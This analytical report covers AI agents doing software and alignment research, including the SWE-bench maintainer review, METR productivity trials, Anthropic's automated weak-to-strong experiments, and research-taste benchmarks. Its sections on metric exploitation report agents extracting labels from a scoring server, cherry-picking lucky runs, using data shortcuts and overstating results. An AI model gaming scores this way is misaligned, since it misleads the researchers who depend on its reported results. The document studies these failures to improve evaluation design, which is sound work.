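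Code that works can still be hard for other engineers to understand and extend. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about Claude's code in this respect, but many believe it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

### Passing tests and passing review

Public benchmarks of everyday software work are now too easy to separate the best models. In SWE-bench, a model receives an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to confirm the paper's results by rerunning the code. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. This skill is useful because researchers often begin by reproducing the work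 they want to extend. However, a model can rerun a paper's code correctly without noticing that the paper's method was unsound.

In March 2026, METR (2026) investigated whether software projects would accept code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have checked for faulty tests. Four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all of the changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

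Maintainers can disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR treated 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

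Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others, more seriously, broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported bug. Passing the tests was therefore an unreliable sign of success even for small repairs, since the human-written fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Larger changes can pass the tests while causing problems elsewhere in many more ways.

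METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. METR also found some evidence that maintainer approval was improving more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

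The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The study's results are therefore consistent with the view of many Anthropic employees that Claude's code was still worse than theirs in late 2025. The study cannot confirm Anthropic's claim that later models caught up, which is based on staff opinions.

### Why the time saved is hard to measure

Even good AI-written code may save no time if engineers spend hours explaining the task and correcting the result. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. METR later suggested that this slowdown is slightly less surprising given that code can pass tests without satisfying a project's maintainers.

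The first trial's result covers the tools used from February to June 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the new results in February 2026 and compared them with the first trial's published results (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
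| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers depended on AI so much that they avoided working without it. Some refused to take part for this reason, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

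Participating developers caused further problems. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they could not easily report how long any single task had taken.

METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much. Its November comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 avoids two of the problems, because METR chose the task, so no one could hold it back, and every participant had an AI model. Amy Deng at METR also examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts of ordinary work by the organisation's technical staff to find an upper limit on the time that agents save. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but researchers have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

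### Reviewing code and choosing goals

When agents write code faster, people have more of it to check. If engineers merge eight times as much code, reviewing it takes eight times as long unless reviewers read faster, skip some of the code, or give part of the job to a machine. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

In response, Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the company merges it. Anthropic looked back at earlier failures of its chatbot service, claude.ai, and found that such a review would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible. That is valuable, because those bugs had got past highly skilled engineers. But the figure leaves out false alarms, which take up engineers' time. As Claude writes more of the code, the automated reviewer will mostly be checking the work of a similar model, and it may miss the mistakes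 that both tend to make.

People may also become worse at reviewing code if they stop writing it. One Anthropic employee had not written any for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An engineer in that position would struggle to judge whether a fix addressed the cause of a failure or only hid the symptoms.

Agents also still cannot do some difficult engineering, including most of OpenAI's complex coding tasks for inference, where a mistake can affect every user of a finished model. People have to do more of this work themselves or divide it into pieces that agents can manage.

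People still choose the goals. Anthropic's engineers set Claude to work on the crashing jobs and oversaw the 800 fixes. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. People have to make these choices more often now that code takes less work to produce. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and Udinmwen reported that a single researcher's agents at OpenAI can cost up to $23,000 a day.

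## Solving an open research problem that has a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents an open problem in alignment research rather than an engineering task such as fixing a crash or speeding up a program. They gave the agents a way to score their answers and let them choose their own methods. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means complete success, the agents reached 0.97, while two human researchers had reached 0.23.

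### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers align current models partly by training them to give answers that people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, perhaps nobody can judge whether the code is safe to run, which would make the ratings unreliable.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied this problem with the models available at the time by replacing the human with a small language model, called the teacher. The teacher labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and a much larger model, called the student, trains on those labels. The research problem is to find a training method that makes the student much better than its teacher.

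The student might learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI hoped it would outperform the teacher, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training on text. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case the labels only have to indicate which part of the model's knowledge the task needs.

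Their experiments partly supported this. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically closed about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded confident predictions. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment training needs. None of their methods worked in every setting.

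### The share of the gap recovered

The score compares three levels of performance. The teacher's own accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is the accuracy of a student trained on correct answers, which shows roughly how much that student is able to do. The accuracy of a student trained on the teacher's labels normally falls between them. Dividing the student's improvement over its teacher by the largest improvement available gives the "performance gap recovered":

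gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap, so its score is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. With these numbers, the human researchers' score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and the agents' 0.97 would mean 79.4%. A student that did worse than its teacher would have a negative score.

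Dividing by the gap allows comparison between tasks of different difficulty, but it magnifies noise, especially when the gap is small. In this example, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the score. If the ceiling were only 64%, the same point would add 0.25. Wen and colleagues therefore needed two models that were far apart in accuracy, and they wanted both to be small so that experiments would run quickly. They used Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

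Calculating the score requires the correct answers. Researchers have these for a practice problem, but they would not have them for a superhuman model doing work that people cannot judge. A high score therefore shows only that a method works on the practice problem. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the practice problem may be easier than the real one. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human behaviour, so they may imitate a human teacher's errors more readily than today's student models imitate a small model's errors. Today's student models were also trained on a great deal of text by people who are good at the tasks, which may make the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

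### Nine agents and a shared forum

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, worked on a dataset of chatbot answers. The student had to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues removed all the correct labels from the agents' sandboxes, the isolated environments where they ran code. Each agent had the code for the methods the human researchers had already tried, as well as tools for training models.

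An agent would propose a hypothesis, test it on a small scale, and train the student if the idea still looked promising. Each training run took less than two hours. The agent then sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and sent back the score. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code, so one agent could build on another's work.

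One of their simpler ideas scored 0.68. The student trained first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on the whole dataset at half the learning rate, so that it would learn a reliable pattern before it trained on the noisier labels. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a direction that separated better answers from worse ones, gave more weight to examples where this direction agreed with the teacher, and combined the predictions of 16 trained students.

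In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents scored much higher when each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Even then, they scored almost three times as high as the people had.

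Agents did worse with more detailed instructions. In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning, coding and training. Agents that followed it started full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea, while agents without a workflow designed a small experiment first. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas written in advance also failed, because many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

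The whole effort took five days and 800 hours of agent time, about 89 hours per agent. It cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

To establish a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was the 0.23. The agents then started from their code. If the two worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate that researchers received in a follow-up study. So the agents may not have been much cheaper. They achieved a much better result on a similar budget, but people had spent only a week on the problem with these particular models and data.

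### Whether the method works elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best methods and applied them to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They let themselves adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. This method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and this student was much weaker at judging code.

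The team next tested one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The result improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, the tested method had scored 0.78, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method on a production model. The tested method compares the teacher's labels with the student's own preferences, and on production data Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct anything.

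Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out those preferences badly, since they asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. That is plausible, and one attempt with one method is weak evidence either way. They also accept a more general explanation, supported by the coding result, that the agents tend to find tricks specific to the models and data they are given. Scoring an agent on one dataset gives it no reason to prefer a method that would work on another.

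### How agents exploit a research metric

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) defines reward hacking in automated research as getting reward by subverting the measurement instead of accomplishing the task. Its examples include inventing result files, editing the grading program, training on test data and reporting only flattering results. Wen and colleagues found several other kinds that none of them had predicted before running the agents.

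Some agents found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models tended to be correct. Others wrote tests and ran the code, which checks whether the code works but not whether a student can learn from a weak teacher. The researchers had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty. They used only the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

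Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their prediction for a single example and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was correct, and if it fell, the old one had been. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Picking lucky results is harder to distinguish from ordinary research. Scores vary from run to run, so an agent can train many student models and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose a method's true score is 0.70 and single runs typically vary by about 0.05. The best of 20 runs will score about 0.79 on average, even though the method hasn't improved. In an extreme case, an agent repeatedly picked the luckiest student and used it to train the next generation.

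Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions. They found that a limit helped only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but the agents saw scores on the same test data throughout, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the method works, because the agents developed it on other data.

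In a July study, METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, then re-ran their final programs to measure how misleading a record of best scores can be. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress, but when re-run, their programs were no better than the one they started from. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made real improvements, though smaller than their records suggested, and METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes. Re-running the winning program takes little effort, but an agent pursuing a high score has little incentive to do it.

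METR's study estimated the budget above which paying human researchers is better value than paying agents. That budget was $3,000 or less for every model tested. Contestants had already heavily optimised the program used in the study, and agents may do best on problems new enough to have easy gains left.

### Two other projects with a metric

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) tried to address some of these weaknesses. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

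The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the distance to a perfect score the trained model had covered, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that covered 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would score (0.9 × 0.9 × 0)^(1/3), which is zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them altogether. A separate Claude model checked their code before each training run.

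The agents found methods that improved performance on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to explain much of why they did here.

Cheating was less common than in April, or at least less successful. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of these involved re-running the same model to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its group.

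The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures they covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and six people's proposals averaged 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

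Even with these precautions, the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were small enough that an ability could fall by about 11 points without triggering a rejection. This left the agents room to sacrifice some instruction following for a higher score. The paper version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops the word "reliably".

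In another test on a production model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but the agent was optimising the same automated audit that produced the 65%, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further training.

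The nearest equivalent in capabilities research is Prime Intellect's NanoGPT runs, in which Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes rules introduced after models exploited the number of samples to pass the contest's statistical test. An agent claiming a record now has to train its program eight times with fixed random seeds, and the average result must beat a slightly stricter target than the official one. A program that only matches the official target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries.

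| Project | What people supplied | What the agents decided | Main protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The question, two models, labelled data, the score and vague starting directions | Hypotheses, experiments and training methods | Human inspection and tests on other datasets |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten failures, several benchmarks for each, the models and a training budget | Training methods and data | A hidden benchmark and a code monitor |
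| Prime Intellect | A working program, a target, a rulebook and a checking program | Changes to the optimizer and how to test them | Eight runs with fixed seeds |

The agents had the most freedom in the weak-to-strong experiment, but they did not choose the question or decide what would count as an answer in any of the three experiments. Within those limits, human direction may matter less than it used to. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

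### The same model without a score

Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many varied ideas may make up for poor research taste. The NanoGPT runs partly support this. Prime Intellect found that almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The better models experimented more carefully. They repeated tests that had borderline results and went back to failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, while weaker models sometimes dropped a good idea because of a bug in their own code. Trying many ideas helps only if the agent can tell which ones worked, and that takes some skill even with a score.

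The same model that did well in Chen's study did badly on problems without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. It had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for each question. The papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

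The agents handled all the engineering and proposed directions close to those of the human authors. But they tested their hypotheses on small, artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

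Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results. The tasks also differed in ways other than whether they had a score. Still, the lack of a score would explain much of this behaviour. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a poor method got a low score and other agents' higher scores were on the forum, so the agents had an obvious reason to keep going. The agents in the open-ended study had no comparable signal that a synthetic dataset was inadequate or that a paper was far from finished.

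People built the datasets, closed loopholes and looked for cheating in the weak-to-strong experiment, so Anthropic understates their part when it says that setting the direction was their only meaningful role. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. They also hope that a general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would ease that bottleneck, since developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success. Such a solution would have to work on tasks unlike those the agents used to find it, and the best method so far scored half as much on coding as on mathematics.

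## Choosing experiments, judging proposals and designing evaluations

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Most researchers must choose between ideas long before they see a result, and a bad choice can waste months. Several groups have tried to measure how well AI systems make such choices, with conflicting results. Models do worse than experts at comparing written research proposals, but one recent model chose experiments more efficiently than people did when the outcome was measurable.

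### A learned sense of what will be informative

How much researchers discover depends on how many experiments they run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. Research judgment, a sense of which experiments will be informative, matters most for choosing. People acquire it by running many experiments and seeing which ones they learned from.

An experiment is informative when its result could change what the researcher does next. Suppose the sparse-attention team gives its method a 30% chance of working in a large model. The large training run costs $1 million, and a success would be worth $3 million. Going straight to the large run has an expected value of 0.3 × $3 million − $1 million, or −$100,000, so the team should drop the idea.

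Now suppose a $50,000 pilot on long documents would reliably show whether the method works. The team would pay for the large run only after a good result, so the expected value of starting with the pilot is 0.3 × ($3 million − $1 million) − $50,000, or $550,000. If the method always does well on short documents, even when it fails on long ones, spending the $50,000 on a pilot with short documents would not help the team decide whether to pay for the large run.

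In practice, both the 30% chance and how reliably the pilot predicts the large run are unknown. Experienced researchers estimate them from what happened to similar ideas, usually without writing anything down. This is also why judgment transfers only partly between fields. A good chemist who moves into AI knows to change one thing at a time, but doesn't know which small-scale results tend to disappear in larger models.

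Coming up with good experiments and recognising them are separate skills. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed directions close to the human authors' own, then tested them on small artificial datasets that could not answer the question. A model that could only recognise good proposals would still be useful, because another model could generate hundreds for it to sort. Recognition is also easier to test, because the tester can prepare the options in advance.

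### The next step in a research session

Anthropic has tested small, everyday choices, using records of its own researchers' work. It searched Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as repeated crashes in a training run or a model's low benchmark score. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that took the session off course before it got back on track.

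Anthropic then showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, beat it 64% of the time.

These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, and it acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a sensible next step 80% of the time. If someone keeps only the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will have chosen well in about 80% of them and will seem far superior. Even a model that chose well only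 64% of the time would make the better choice in 64% of these moments, although the researcher would be better overall.

That calculation assumes the researcher and the model make mistakes independently. Whatever misled the researcher would often mislead the model too, so the real moments were probably harder for the model than an average decision. Nobody can tell from the published figures which of these two effects is larger. A fair comparison would need a random sample of decisions, including the many that went well.

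The comparison between models is more reliable, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The judge is another source of doubt, partly because it was a Claude model judging other Claude models. It had the result of the path the researcher took, but had to guess where untried suggestions would have led. It may also have favoured suggestions that resembled the eventual solution, even when the evidence available before the detour gave little reason to expect it.

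Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such next-step decisions, so the test is relevant to whether a model could eventually run an investigation by itself. The argument is convincing for debugging, where a wrong turn may waste an afternoon and the researcher soon notices. It is less convincing for choosing a project or a measure of success, because an early mistake there affects all later work.

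Agents have done poorly on those choices. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5, which completed some software tasks that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

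METR described a similar pattern in its progress report for March to June, based partly on eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to verify, agents could complete projects that take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker when a challenge required strategic judgment.

### Comparing research proposals

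A research group also has to decide which projects to start. *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well models make this decision in AI safety. In each of the benchmark's 92 questions, a model reads two research proposals and must pick the one that experienced safety researchers preferred.

They chose human preferences as the answer key because much safety research has no other. Some of it involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, or working out whether a model is being deceptive, which requires attributing beliefs and intentions to it. But researchers often disagree about proposals, so the team looked for cases in which researchers agree.

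The team started with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that could have prompted each one, and the team added more questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals in response to the questions, so all the proposals in the benchmark are AI-written. Its instructions included summaries of different papers to make the proposals vary.

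Next, safety researchers rated the proposals in sets of three that answered the same question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 overall, for its high-level idea and for its approach, and stated how confident they were. Four researchers rated each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were substantive, such as whether a technique would work, while others had mundane causes, such as one person misreading the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose overall scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left the 92 pairs, with estimated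 agreement of 77%.

The 77% agreement figure relies on scores that may come from different researchers, so one strict marker can reverse the order of two proposals. The team used this method because some pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and in many of these no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, the team took the score of a randomly chosen researcher from the other discussion pair, then checked whether the two scores put the proposals in the same order as the benchmark. When the team used only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 of the 92 proposal pairs.

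The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, though both are among the best on general tests of agents.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% on average. Over 92 questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, which puts Fable 5 just under two standard deviations above chance. A single model would rarely score that high by guessing, but the team tested many models, and the highest of many scores usually owes something to luck. TASTE shows fairly clearly that models trail experts on these pairs, but it doesn't clearly show that any model does better than guessing, and it can't rank the models against each other.

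Fable 5 did better on proposals that answered different questions, getting 69% of 74 such pairs right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got about 51 right and only about 4 of the remaining 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this is because, when both proposals answer the same question, models seem to pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it. An expert might prefer a proposal that strays from the question towards a more important one. A developer might be able to correct this with better instructions, so the overall score may understate the model's knowledge of research.

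### What agreement with experts can measure

A score of 77% can sound like a low standard for human experts, but imperfect judges agree with each other less often than each of them is right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and every researcher identifies it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each is right 87% of the time, they agree about 77% of the time. The same formula gives the accuracy implied by the other figures.

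| Preferences | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% | 80% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

Under this model, even a perfect judge would score only 87% on TASTE, because the answer key would be wrong on the other 13%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. The first row probably understates the researchers' ability, because many of the unfiltered pairs may have had no clear winner.

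The calculation also depends on researchers making their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Safety researchers read the same papers and talk to each other. If most of them underrate a method, a model that rates it correctly will lose marks. Agreement with experts can therefore show that a model has learned their preferences, but it cannot show whether they were right or that the model has surpassed them. None of the scores depend on what happened when someone carried out the proposals.

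The selection of pairs in TASTE also favours people in the comparison with models, because it keeps pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. Anthropic's next-step study favoured the model instead, because it kept moments when the human had chosen badly. A research lead usually faces harder choices between several proposals that all look good, and human agreement on those might be little better than the 53% before discussion.

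A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. A research group deciding how to spend three months would look up earlier work and perhaps run a quick test. Models that can search the literature and write code might gain more from doing this than people would, because they can read and test much faster.

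### Choosing experiments by their results

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by waiting to see what a piece of research led to. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* does this with a benchmark called TastyBench, which uses citations. It ranks papers by citation velocity,

V(t) = dC/dt

where C is the total number of citations a paper has received by time t. In practice, this means counting citations in fixed periods and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the paper's rank. The benchmark then tests whether a model can predict which approaches will yield insights or improvements before anyone carries them out.

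Citations measure something that expert ratings miss, since researchers usually cite work they have found useful. But they also cite papers because the laboratory is famous or the subject is fashionable, and sometimes to point out an error. Unpublished company research gets no citations, however useful it is.

Models may also remember what happened to a published paper, in which case they can predict it correctly without judgment. One commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a discussion of whether models can plan follow-up experiments, proposed a check for this. The tester gives the model only a paper's title and authors and asks it to recall as many details as possible, then asks the same of a second model trained before the paper appeared. The second model's answers show how much a model can guess from the title and authors, and any further details the first model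 gets right are probably remembered.

A direct way to test a model's choice of experiments is to run them. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports on such a test, TasteVal, built by P-Zero Research. The model under test proposes experiments and the same separate coding agent always implements them, so a model can't get a better result by writing better code. Across eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human baseline using about 43% of the experimental resources. That is equivalent to getting about 2.3 times as much from each unit of computing power (1 / 0.43).

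This result seems to contradict TASTE, where the best model was far behind people. Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5, which may explain part of the difference, but the two benchmarks also test different decisions. TasteVal measures resources saved, which makes sense only if each task has a measurable result, so its tasks probably resemble the weak-to-strong problem more than a choice between safety projects. Measurable results also allow a model to use an early experiment to correct a poor guess about the next one, whereas TASTE gives the model two documents and one chance to choose.

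EconoTimes describes TasteVal as a narrow test that does not show that models are better than humans at research overall, which seems right. But choosing the next experiment is part of what people ordinarily mean by research judgment, and a model has done better at it than the human baseline.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

If evaluation design becomes the main bottleneck in automated research, as Wen and colleagues expect, it matters whether models can do it too. METR tested this with a task in its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. Models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs.

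A useful evaluation has to measure an ability that affects some decision, and be difficult but not impossible. The designer also has to anticipate how agents will cheat, which is hard even for experienced people. Wen and colleagues failed to foresee several of the loopholes their agents found. A design can look convincing on paper and still be useless, because such flaws often appear only after someone has run the evaluation.

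According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The summary also says that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both results and treats the higher rating as promising but short of useful. Both results can be true if METR's bar is a minimum standard of quality and a design has to be considerably better before METR will use staff time to build and run it.

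These labels are too coarse to show how fast models are improving. A model could move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" through a large improvement or a small one near the boundary, and the labels don't show how much more it has to improve before someone would use its designs. METR's time horizons avoid this problem because METR measures them in hours of human work.

Faisal notes that METR also has few tasks of this kind, because a qualified person has to spend time judging each attempt. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are much harder to study than verifiable ones, and especially hard to quantify. He expects trends for them to remain difficult to establish.

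In another of METR's November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA). METR (2026) describes LMCA as a conceptual reasoning dataset of arguments with ratings, and lists it among the five tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. METR had also used it to evaluate Mythos 5.1 earlier that month.

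This task bears directly on what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. If models could score arguments reliably, developers could use them to grade other models' conceptual work, and so train those models on many graded examples. If the grader's judgment is poor, the training will reward arguments that appeal to the grader rather than good ones. As in TASTE, human ratings are an imperfect standard. No experiment can settle which side of a philosophical dispute is right, so a model that disagrees with the raters may occasionally be correct.

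Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update for *MIT Technology Review*, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Opus 5.5's results are consistent with his view. It chose experiments efficiently in TasteVal, but its evaluation designs were still only borderline. Anthropic writes in the system card that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

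### Whether models can learn judgment from training

Some researchers expect models' judgment to improve in the same way as their other skills, but later. Others think judgment depends on a kind of feedback that current training rarely provides.

Anthropic presents the first view as the less conservative reading of its own data. AI systems once failed at explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes, and solving linguistic riddles, and later became good at all three. Research taste might follow the same course. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step study fits this view, as does the progress on METR's evaluation-design task. Baig and colleagues also think future models could close the gap on TASTE.

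The comparison with jokes has a weakness. The internet contains many jokes with explanations, and almost anyone can tell whether an explanation is right. Records of research decisions are much rarer. A published paper usually describes the experiments that worked, with a tidy justification that the authors may have written afterwards. It seldom describes the projects they considered and dropped, or why. Even a model that has read every paper in a field has therefore seen few of the choices that led to the results.

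The other view starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review* points out that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

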